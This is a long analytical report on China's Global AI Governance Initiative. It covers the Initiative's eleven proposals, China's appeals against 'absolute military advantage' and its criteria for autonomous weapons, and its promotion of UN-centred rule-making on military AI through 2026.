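# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its presentation in security forums

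## What the Initiative is and what it says

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short Chinese policy statement on how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. It has a brief preamble and eleven proposals, most of them on civilian matters such as privacy, bias and access to technology. It devotes one sentence each to military AI, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and a possible UN body. It does not mention military advantage, although Chinese officials have since presented it together with an appeal to states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. That appeal comes from a position paper that China submitted to a UN weapons conference in December 2021.

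### The announcement

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. Leaders and senior representatives of more than 20 countries attended the opening in the Great Hall of the People, according to *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The speakers included Vladimir Putin and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

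Xi's keynote, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), set out eight steps for Belt and Road cooperation. It named the Initiative in one sentence of the fifth step, on science and technology, just after a plan to raise the number of joint laboratories to 100. In the next sentence, Xi offered other countries more dialogue on AI. None of the eight steps dealt with military affairs. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the Initiative's text the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

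Several other governments were then writing rules for AI. Britain was about to host its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) argued that the summit could yield first steps but no international regulatory framework. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* noted at the time that the EU was in the last legislative phase of its AI Act and that Guterres was assembling an advisory body on AI. The G7 countries were developing their own rules through the Hiroshima process. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* called the timing striking and pointed out that Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries only that August, as an alternative to efforts centred on rich, AI-producing states.

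In Beijing's view, then, no existing proposal represented countries outside those groups. The state-run Global Times (2023) was more combative on launch day, contrasting the Initiative's openness with American "restrictions and blockade" and saying that Western countries were writing AI rules mostly to protect their own interests. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, the political scientist Naoko Eto explained the choice of venue similarly, arguing that China, despite its cutting-edge technology, gains by distinguishing itself from the other industrialised nations and speaking as a developing country.

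China still took part in the Bletchley Park summit. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, and China agreed to the summit's declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation promoted the Initiative there and asked for more representation of developing countries. The Initiative gave the delegation its own position to present at a summit hosted by another country, a more modest use than the rivalry in the Global Times coverage suggests.

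### The eleven proposals

Each proposal is a single paragraph with no number or heading. The usual division into development, security and governance comes from a statement issued the same day, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The spokesperson did not assign each proposal to a group, and some would fit in two, so the sorting below is rough. It follows the official English version, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

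Two proposals are mainly about development. In the first, China calls for "people-centered" AI that raises human wellbeing and helps with problems such as climate change. In the fourth, it says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also favours open-source sharing and opposes "exclusive groups" and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. China names no country here, though American limits on chip exports are the obvious target.

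Five fall under security, in a broad sense of the word:

- The second proposal asks those who supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs.
- The third covers terrorism, crime and military AI.
- The fifth recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and asks developers to make them explainable, traceable and always "under human control".
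- The sixth deals with privacy and data security.
- The tenth encourages the use of AI itself to prevent AI risks.

The phrase "human control" in the fifth proposal could be misread as the term used in debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that people direct a weapon, answer for it and can stop it. In the Initiative, the phrase appears in a sentence about research and development bodies, alongside data accuracy and predictability, with no reference to weapons. The wording is general, so it may well cover them, but readers looking for China's position on human control of weapons will need other Chinese documents.

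The remaining four proposals concern governance. The seventh opposes bias and discrimination, the eighth calls for ethical review and clear accountability, and the ninth calls for wide participation, decisions by consensus and a gradual approach. The eleventh calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice and receive help in building their capacity, and it supports discussions within the UN framework to establish an international institution to govern AI.

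### The three security passages

The third proposal begins with a general appeal to develop AI for good and respect the relevant international laws, followed by two of the passages that matter most for international security. In the first, China writes that countries should jointly "prevent and fight against the misuse and malicious use" of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". In the second, it asks "all countries, especially major countries," to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" when they research, develop and apply AI for military purposes. The Initiative contains nothing else on military AI. It does not define prudence, give an example of irresponsible use, or name any type of weapon.

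In the third and final passage, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up "an international institution to govern AI", and wants major questions of AI development, security and governance coordinated internationally. The text commits China only to supporting these discussions, and leaves open what powers the institution would have and whether it would deal with military AI.

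The word "advantage" does not appear in the English text. The Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, contains it once (优势, *youshi*), in the second proposal, where China opposes using advantages in AI technology to manipulate opinion and spread disinformation. The Chinese sentence on military AI matches the English one and does not contain the word.

The spokesperson's remarks on launch day, 18 October, did not mention military advantage either. They listed what the ministry regarded as the Initiative's core components: people-centred development, equality between countries, risk testing, governance by broad consensus, discussions at the UN and help for developing countries. They also omitted military AI and terrorist misuse, so the ministry's summary included only one of the three security passages, the one on the UN. This is fairly good evidence that China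 did not launch the Initiative chiefly as an arms control proposal.

Later official writing makes the separate origins of the Initiative and the 2021 position paper harder to see. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, credits both documents in one sentence with the proposal that major countries be prudent and responsible about military AI. The Initiative does contain this wording, but readers who see the two documents paired may wrongly attribute the rest of the position paper to the Initiative too.

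### Legal status and circulation at the UN

The Initiative is not binding. It has no signatories, because China issued it alone and did not open it for signature. It sets no timetable and provides no way to verify what states do. Its wording is mostly advisory. China "calls on" countries to exchange information, introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest", and phrases nearly all of them with "should". The third proposal opens with a "must", but the principle that follows, developing AI for good, is too general to test compliance against. Eto judged that the document "is short and lacks depth".

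Chinese officials have sometimes described the Initiative in stronger terms. At a briefing for Chinese and foreign media on 24 November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration presented it as a "solemn commitment" by China to develop and apply AI safely, according to the state television account translated in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. This has some value as a political statement, because China is a major country and the Initiative's request for prudence therefore applies to it. Other governments can quote that request back to China, but they would have no agreed standard for showing a breach.

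China quickly put the text on record at the UN. Zhang (2023) sent it to the Secretary-General "for your reference" in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it on 30 October as document A/78/565. Circulating a letter this way puts a state's position before the other members, but the Assembly does not vote on the contents, and the document number does not mean it has endorsed them.

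The letter names five items of the Assembly's agenda, and the choice tells us something about how China's diplomats classified the text.

| Agenda item | Subject |
|---|---|
| 15 | Information and communications technologies for sustainable development |
| 19 (a) | Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development |
| 94 | Information and telecommunications in the context of international security |
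| 106 | The convention banning biological and toxin weapons |
| 108 | Use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes |

The first two are development items, and the other three concern security or crime. Item 94 covers state conduct in cyberspace, and item 108 fits the Initiative's passage on criminal groups. Item 106 is harder to explain because the Initiative does not mention biology. Perhaps the diplomats were thinking of terrorists using AI to make pathogens, but the letter gives no reason. None of the five items deals with conventional or autonomous weapons, the subject under which China submitted its 2021 position paper.

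### Its place among China's other initiatives

Xi has put forward several programmes with similar names: the Global Development Initiative (2021), the Global Security Initiative (2022) and the Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023). When the AI Initiative appeared, the foreign ministry spokesperson called it part of China's effort to advance all three. Eto, writing in December 2023, thought it might extend the series into a fourth domain, science and technology. Instead, the fourth in the series was the Global Governance Initiative of 2025, a broader programme on international institutions whose name differs only in lacking the word "AI". Officials now call these four, without the AI Initiative, the "four major global initiatives". In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, named the four and then the Global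 AI Governance Initiative separately.

The AI Initiative is less closely tied to the Global Security Initiative than some speeches imply. The Chinese central government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), published in February of that year, before the AI Initiative existed, already listed international security governance of AI and other emerging technologies as the fifteenth of twenty priorities. It refers to China's earlier position papers on military applications and on ethics. Chen (2024), in *Jointly Acting on the Global Security Initiative*, a speech by a vice foreign minister at the Xiangshan Forum, then counted the AI Initiative among the things China had done under the Global Security Initiative's guidance. This grouping is partly retrospective, since Chen's list also included China's Global Initiative on Data Security, which dates from 2020, two years before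 the Global Security Initiative. Chen grouped the AI Initiative under security at a defence conference, although Xi had presented the same text under science and technology at a development summit.

### The Beijing Xiangshan Forum

That conference is the main setting in which Chinese officials have presented the Initiative to a military audience. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) calls it China's flagship defence conference. The China Association for Military Science started it in 2006, according to *IISS President Prof. Yu Tiejun Attends the 12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, published by Peking University's IISS, and China Daily names the China Institute for International Strategic Studies as co-host. The association is subordinate to the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan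 Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*, and Jamestown regards the event as a prominent part of China's security propaganda for foreign audiences. The forum still draws wide attendance. The organisers counted about 2,000 guests in September 2026, according to *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026), and CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) listed Singapore's defence minister and a North Korean vice defence minister among the delegates. Around 200 experts and scholars took part alongside the official delegations, according to *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026). *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Chaturvedy, 2018) describes the event as "track 1.5", the diplomatic term for a mixture of official talks (track 1) and talks among private experts (track 2). Ministers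 and serving officers share panels with retired generals and academics, so a remark made at Xiangshan may be government policy or one professor's opinion, depending on who was speaking.

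## Military advantage and terrorist misuse

China made its appeal against "absolute military advantage" in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It submitted the paper to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, described the paper as China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

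### The wording from 2021 to 2026

On strategic security, the position paper asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". On military policy, it opposes using "advantages in AI technology" to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

Li combined the two points in his speech. He said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Chinese state television's report of the speech uses 绝对军事优势 (*juedui junshi youshi*), which the foreign ministry translates as "absolute military advantage", so "superiority" is only a different translation of the same phrase.

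The Initiative of October 2023 keeps the request for prudence almost word for word but omits the clause on absolute advantage. The point about using advantages remains only in the Chinese text, in a passage on manipulating opinion and interfering abroad that does not mention territorial security or war. The military sentence is probably milder partly because the setting was a development summit. A Chinese paper on autonomous weapons from July 2022 had already asked for prudence without mentioning absolute advantage.

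Six weeks after the launch, China's defence ministry drew on both texts without saying which demand came from which. At a press conference on 30 November 2023, a journalist asked about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military uses of AI. According to the ministry's transcript, spokesperson Wu Qian cited the Initiative and then China's position papers at the UN. Wu then called for prudence, which is in both texts, and opposed using AI advantages against other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, which comes from the 2021 position paper. Wu did not use the phrase "absolute military advantage".

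China was more careful in April 2025, when it sent the UN its views on military AI under a General Assembly resolution. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the 2021 position paper and attributes only the request for prudence to the Initiative. It then lists suggestions. In the first, China asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage "through AI" or undermine others' "legitimate security interests". The 2021 sentence had not tied the advantage to AI so explicitly, although Li's speech had. Because the list directly follows the description of the Initiative, a hurried reader could mistake it for the Initiative's contents.

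China has used the phrase on and off since then. The arms control white paper of November 2025 omits it from its section on military AI. In February 2026, Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, used a sharper version at the REAIM summit in Spain, one of a series of meetings on responsible military AI held outside the UN. He said countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to the ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That June, Shen Jian, the current disarmament ambassador, spoke at UN talks on military AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a summary of the speech, mentions prudence and human control but not military advantage, and invokes the broader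 Global Governance Initiative instead of the AI one.

The Chinese foreign ministry's index, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, is of little help in tracing the phrase. It lists seven documents, including the Initiative and the April 2025 submission, but not the 2021 position paper.

### What the appeal covers

None of these documents defines absolute military advantage, but they seem to accept an ordinary one. In its 2021 position paper, China assumes that countries will develop "advanced weapon systems", and it objects to using an AI advantage against another country's sovereignty, not to having one. Chinese military writers want such an advantage, and an article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued that "decision advantage" gained through AI would become a key to winning wars. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised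 the article and the position paper in the same issue.

The 2021 text follows its mention of "absolute" advantage with a list of dangers: miscalculation, lost trust, escalation and damage to the "global strategic balance". This list is the best clue to the term's meaning. It suggests that an advantage becomes absolute when it leaves other major powers unable to deter an attack. AI that could find all of a rival's missile submarines might qualify, but this is an interpretation, and the Chinese texts give no such example.

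China words the appeal generally but uses the idea largely to criticise American policy. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its armaments and provoking confrontation between blocs. University of Technology Sydney (2025) identifies that country as the United States.

The position paper distinguishes legitimate defence from hegemony by purpose. It accepts stronger defences but says that military AI must never become a tool to "start a war or pursue hegemony". The same drone could serve either purpose, and the paper does not say who would decide which one it serves.

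The appeal's wording, "refrain from" and "self-restraint", leaves each government to limit itself, and the position paper does not prohibit any class of weapon. The July 2022 paper contains something closer to a ban.

### The 2022 criteria and a drone swarm

In its working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, China (2022) proposed dividing such weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It gave five basic characteristics of an unacceptable system:

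- **Lethality:** it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

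China suggested that states "could consider" a legal ban on systems with all five features, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers. The paper's list is "not limited to" these five, so China could add to it. Under the paper, an acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it, and its use must comply with the laws of war.

Suppose an army has a launcher with 96 attack drones. One operator selects a search area and orders the launch. Software then decides which vehicles in the area are enemy command posts and sends drones to destroy them. As long as the radio link works, the operator can call off the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drones carry on and nobody can stop them.

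The table applies the four main documents to this swarm, as if they were binding.

| Document | Would forbid | Would permit | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 position paper | Using the swarm to start a war or pursue hegemony; fielding it without human control | A swarm for legitimate defence that people control | Whether a person must approve each target |
| July 2022 paper | A swarm with all five characteristics | A highly autonomous swarm that people can always suspend | A swarm with only some of the five |
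| The Initiative | Nothing specific to weapons | Any use that counts as prudent and responsible | What prudence requires; whether its general phrase on human control covers weapons |
| April 2025 submission | Using the swarm for invasion or hegemony; fielding it without human control | A swarm for legitimate defence that people control | When AI weapons add up to absolute advantage |

Wu and Li Chijiang both ask for weapons to remain under human control without describing what control involves, so their statements would not change the result much.

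The ban proposed in the 2022 criteria would cover few weapons that existing law allows. After losing its link, the swarm is lethal, unstoppable and arguably autonomous. But it looks for a particular kind of vehicle, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not evolve if its software stays fixed during the mission. It would therefore fall outside the ban, but would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. The paper does not say how to treat weapons that fall between the two categories. A machine that did kill regardless of target would already violate the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians.

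For acceptable systems, China would let countries decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". Two governments could apply the paper to the same swarm and reach different conclusions.

### No threshold, no inspection

The main objection to the appeal is that nobody can tell when a country has broken it. "Absolute" has no threshold, and China has proposed no inspections or declarations that would let others check. Verification would be hard even with a clear threshold, because inspectors can count missiles but may not be able to see a software update that transforms a drone. Chinese journalist Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, explaining why neither China nor the United States signed the REAIM summit's declaration, wrote that military secrecy makes any international rules extremely hard to verify and enforce, according to Geopolitechs' summary. Jin added that countries fear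 their rivals would free-ride on the rules or violate them.

China is openly building military AI. Li Chijiang, the deputy director who criticised the obsession with absolute advantage, said in the same statement that China "will advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons, command and other military functions.

A 2026 demonstration closely resembles the swarm described above. On 25 March, state television showed the Atlas drone system, whose launch vehicle carries the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. CCTV's *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026) reports that the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets at a test range, launched its drones and hit the vehicle. One operator can control up to 96 drones. An engineer told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified"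 the vehicle and would now carry out "an autonomous strike". *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that in another state television video, the company's engineers said the drones could finish a mission with "zero signal" and "without human controls". If the engineers' description of their own product is accurate, the system can operate in a way that China's papers on human control are meant to rule out. The footage also shows an operator at work, but it does not make clear whether that person approved the strike or could have stopped it.

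The People's Liberation Army's purchasing records provide broader evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the army issued in 2023 and 2024. They included requests for software to support targeting and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for technology to counter perceived American advantages, for example by detecting American ships and submarines. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system, so they are evidence of what the army wanted to try rather than what it has in service.

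None of this clearly violates the appeal, because a swarm or a targeting program falls far short of absolute advantage on any reasonable definition. Critics see this as a weakness, since China can comply with its own words while developing almost any AI weapon it wants. Ellis (2026) notes in the master's thesis *Silver Tongued* that earlier researchers had already observed China promoting regulation of autonomous weapons abroad while developing them at home.

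### China's reply and its criticism of the United States

China replies that it is strengthening a legitimate defence, will not join an arms race and is open about its policy. The defence argument is consistent with the documents, in which China never asked anyone to give up military AI. But it does little to reassure other countries, since governments generally describe their own weapons as defensive.

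In the white paper, the government says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". This promise is harder to accept because the government also says that China modernises in line with "global military revolution trends" and its security needs. A country that sets its pace by what other armed forces do is behaving much like a participant in a race, whatever its intentions.

Li Chijiang promised transparency about policy, but not about capabilities. The white paper similarly says that, for nuclear weapons, transparency of "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. China publishes a good deal, including its position papers and footage of Atlas. But how its next-generation weapons work and how widely it has deployed them remain state secrets, according to a Reuters investigation carried by TechCentral. Probasco and colleagues add that the purchasing requests they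 studied are no longer accessible online. Other governments have few means of checking China's stated intentions.

China has also criticised American military use of AI. On 11 March 2026, a journalist asked the defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, a ministry spokesperson, warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and against giving algorithms power over life and death, and said the result could resemble the film *The Terminator*. In the ministry's English text, China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". The Chinese version uses 绝对军事霸权, "absolute military hegemony", which merges two ideas that the 2021 position paper kept separate.

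Parts of this criticism are sound. Unrestricted use would conflict with China's published principles, and Jiang's objection to algorithms deciding who dies is easier to apply than the appeal about absolute advantage. But Jiang was responding to press reports and did not show that an algorithm had made the decision in any particular American strike. The same standard also creates a difficulty for China, whose state broadcaster presented an "autonomous strike" by Chinese drones as an achievement two weeks later. The cases are not equivalent, because the drones' target was a vehicle on a test range, but China has not said publicly what an operator of Atlas must approve before the drones attack people.

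### Terrorists, criminals and open-source AI

The Initiative calls on countries to fight misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, all of them users outside government. The 2021 position paper does not mention these groups. It refers to misuse of weapon systems and to "proliferation risks", meaning the danger that military AI will spread to more users. The Initiative omits the concern about proliferation.

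The list of groups is fairly narrow and would not obviously cover a lone hacker without a political motive or a criminal gang that works within one country. The text does not define "terrorists" or "extreme forces", so each government can apply the terms to its own opponents. The passage creates no mechanism for control and contains no call for states to share intelligence, report incidents, screen customers or restrict the export of dangerous systems.

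It is also in tension with the fourth proposal, in which China calls for countries to make AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". (The Chinese verb, 鼓励, is closer to "encourages".) Anyone can copy an openly released model, including the groups named in the previous paragraph of the Initiative, and the developer cannot recall it or see how people use it. Researchers are already adapting general models for military work. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, is using DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to improve drone swarms' decisions against small aircraft and other drones, according to a 2025 patent filing described in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. A terrorist group would have far fewer engineers and less equipment, but it could start from the same kind of model.

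There is still a reasonable case for openness. It gives poorer countries access to technology they could not build, which is one of the Initiative's main aims, and it lets outside researchers look for flaws. Governments could also reconcile the two proposals by using the risk tests in the fifth to decide which models are too dangerous to release. The Initiative does not suggest this, and its call for open-source AI makes no exception for dangerous systems.

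Later Chinese documents add a little. In October 2024, China's delegation to the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, described help for developing countries as a core part of the Initiative (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, 2024). The delegation spoke in general terms about avoiding misuse of AI and encouraged discussion of AI and chemical security. In the April 2025 submission, China asks states to reduce proliferation risks without hindering innovation or peaceful uses, but does not say how.

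The most specific additions are in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which the World AI Conference in Shanghai published that July. The plan calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. The word "non-sensitive" implies a limit on sharing that the Initiative lacked, but the plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive. It also proposes exploring ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, though it does not mention terrorism. Tracing could help when people use a model through a company's servers, but would be much less useful when they download the model and run it privately.

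China has firmer rules for physical weapons than for AI. According to the 2025 white paper, China sells arms only to sovereign states, refuses buyers without government authorisation, and requires recipients to promise not to pass the weapons on without its consent. These rules should stop a Chinese company from selling a swarm like Atlas to a militia. For AI, the white paper says only that China takes "necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks". It does not identify the measures or say whether they apply to a model that anyone can download.

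## The United Nations as the place to make rules

Chinese officials usually name the United Nations as the place to settle such questions. The text of the Initiative that Zhang sent to the UN makes a narrower commitment, to support "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. This wording leaves open whether the institution itself would belong to the UN.

### Three meanings of "UN-centred"

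China's position is usually described as "UN-centred" governance, a term that can refer to an institution, a negotiation or a rule. A UN institution would be a permanent body with its own staff and mandate. In a UN-led negotiation, governments bargain over a text, and the result can be a treaty, a voluntary declaration or nothing. Neither an institution nor a negotiation guarantees a rule that every state accepts. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over a major power's objection, but its resolutions on arms and technology are recommendations, so the states that opposed it have no duty to comply.

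The Initiative mentions an institution in its last proposal. In the ninth, China asks for "consensus-based decision-making" with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which is closer to a rule that everyone accepts. The Initiative does not call for treaty negotiations on military AI or any other subject.

Chinese officials have since described the UN's role in several ways. In September 2024, China and African countries agreed to build AI governance frameworks with the UN as the main channel, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, a log of Chinese outreach abroad. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi spoke of the UN's "important role" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The wording is weaker on military AI. Li Chijiang referred to the UN's "due role" at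 the REAIM summit in February 2026, and Shen Jian referred to "an appropriate role" at UN talks that June. These phrases come from translations and summaries, so a single adjective may not mean much. None of the statements gives the UN a specific task.

### The argument for the UN

China does not set out its case as one argument, but its documents supply the steps:

1. The risks of AI reach every state.
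2. Rules are legitimate only if every state can take part in making them.
3. Only the UN has universal membership.
4. The UN should therefore be the main channel for making rules.

China calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries" in the Initiative's preamble. In the 2025 Action Plan, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that only "global solidarity" can make AI safe and reliable. Few governments would disagree that the risks of AI are shared, but the means of reducing them lie mainly with the handful of countries that build most of the advanced military AI. A deal among those countries could remove much of the danger sooner than talks among all 193 UN members. Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'* reports that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, has said that China and the United States should lead the rule-making. China can reply that a bargain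 between two powers would not cover the other armies and armed groups that acquire the same technology. That is a good reason to involve the UN, though not necessarily to make it the main channel.

The best evidence for the point about legitimacy comes from the UN advisory body on AI that Guterres was assembling when Xi announced the Initiative. The body looked at seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none.

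Including everyone takes time, however, and armies may field the weapons before governments agree on the rules. A smaller group can start sooner and widen later, which is roughly how military AI reached the UN. The General Assembly took up the subject only in 2024, after talks in groups outside the UN, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces that year's resolution to the REAIM summits. Defenders of the UN route answer that latecomers tend to receive a finished text they can only accept or refuse. This is a fair complaint about binding rules, but it has less force against voluntary pledges, in which a government promises only how its own forces will behave.

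Universal membership is the easiest premise to defend, since no other body working on AI comes close to the UN's 193 members. But members can stay away or disagree, and some UN forums are smaller, such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the convention decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement.

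Major powers have used this leverage. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced report about UN talks in Geneva that September. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent the final 15 hours revising the text and deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. In November, parties to the convention agreed to start drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the deal does not settle whether future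 measures will be binding.

A permanent institution might have the same trouble. Nabil (2023) argued in *Global AI Governance and the UN* that a single agency with a very broad remit would struggle with its members' rival strategic priorities and political values, and preferred separate AI programmes within existing UN bodies. Supporters of consensus can fairly reply that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would omit the armed forces that matter most. But a text that all three can accept may not restrict them much.

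China has an interest in having AI rules made at the UN, because a state developing military AI loses little by insisting on a forum that moves slowly and cannot bind it without its consent. The preference may still be sincere, and many countries with no advanced AI industry share it. China's actions at the UN are a better guide than guesses about its motives.

### Resolutions and votes

China's clearest success at the UN concerns civilian AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China introduced the resolution and 143 states co-sponsored it. China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons called it the first global consensus document devoted to the subject. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends to continue this work, and representatives of more than 80 countries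 attended its first meeting that December. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, cited the Initiative as the basis for the group's work, according to Lingua Sinica.

This is real leadership, and it follows from the Initiative's request to help developing countries. That leadership did not extend to military AI, which the Assembly first considered that autumn. The Netherlands and South Korea drafted the military resolution, and more than 60 delegations co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The table combines that committee vote with the Assembly's votes of 1 December 2025, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

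| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Voted against | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2024 | 165, 2, 6 | North Korea, Russia | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Lethal autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained |
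| AI in nuclear command and control, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Did not oppose |

On the two military AI resolutions, China must have either voted in favour or not voted. Either way, it was less hostile to UN discussion than Russia, and by 2025 less hostile than the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed its successor, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

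The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. China was also the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against it, although it may have been among the 44 states that abstained.

China's abstention on the autonomous weapons resolution is harder to reconcile with its position, because the resolution offered a UN-led path towards rules on these weapons. In it, the Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China had chosen the same convention for its own 2021 paper, so dislike of the venue cannot fully explain the abstention. When the First Committee voted on the draft one paragraph at a time in November 2025, China abstained even on the opening paragraph, which 144 states supported and only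 Russia opposed, according to the United Nations voting record.

In autumn 2026, the resolution on military AI passed for a third year running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), from the South Korean government's website. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported that support for the autonomous weapons resolution was almost the same as a year earlier.

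### The June 2026 exchanges

The military AI resolution of December 2025 also provided for three days of informal exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Delegates discussed the Secretary-General's 2025 report, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) identifies as the first on military AI.

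Participants considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary steps, such as exchanging information or pledging to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, though most agreed that more consultations would be useful. The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure.

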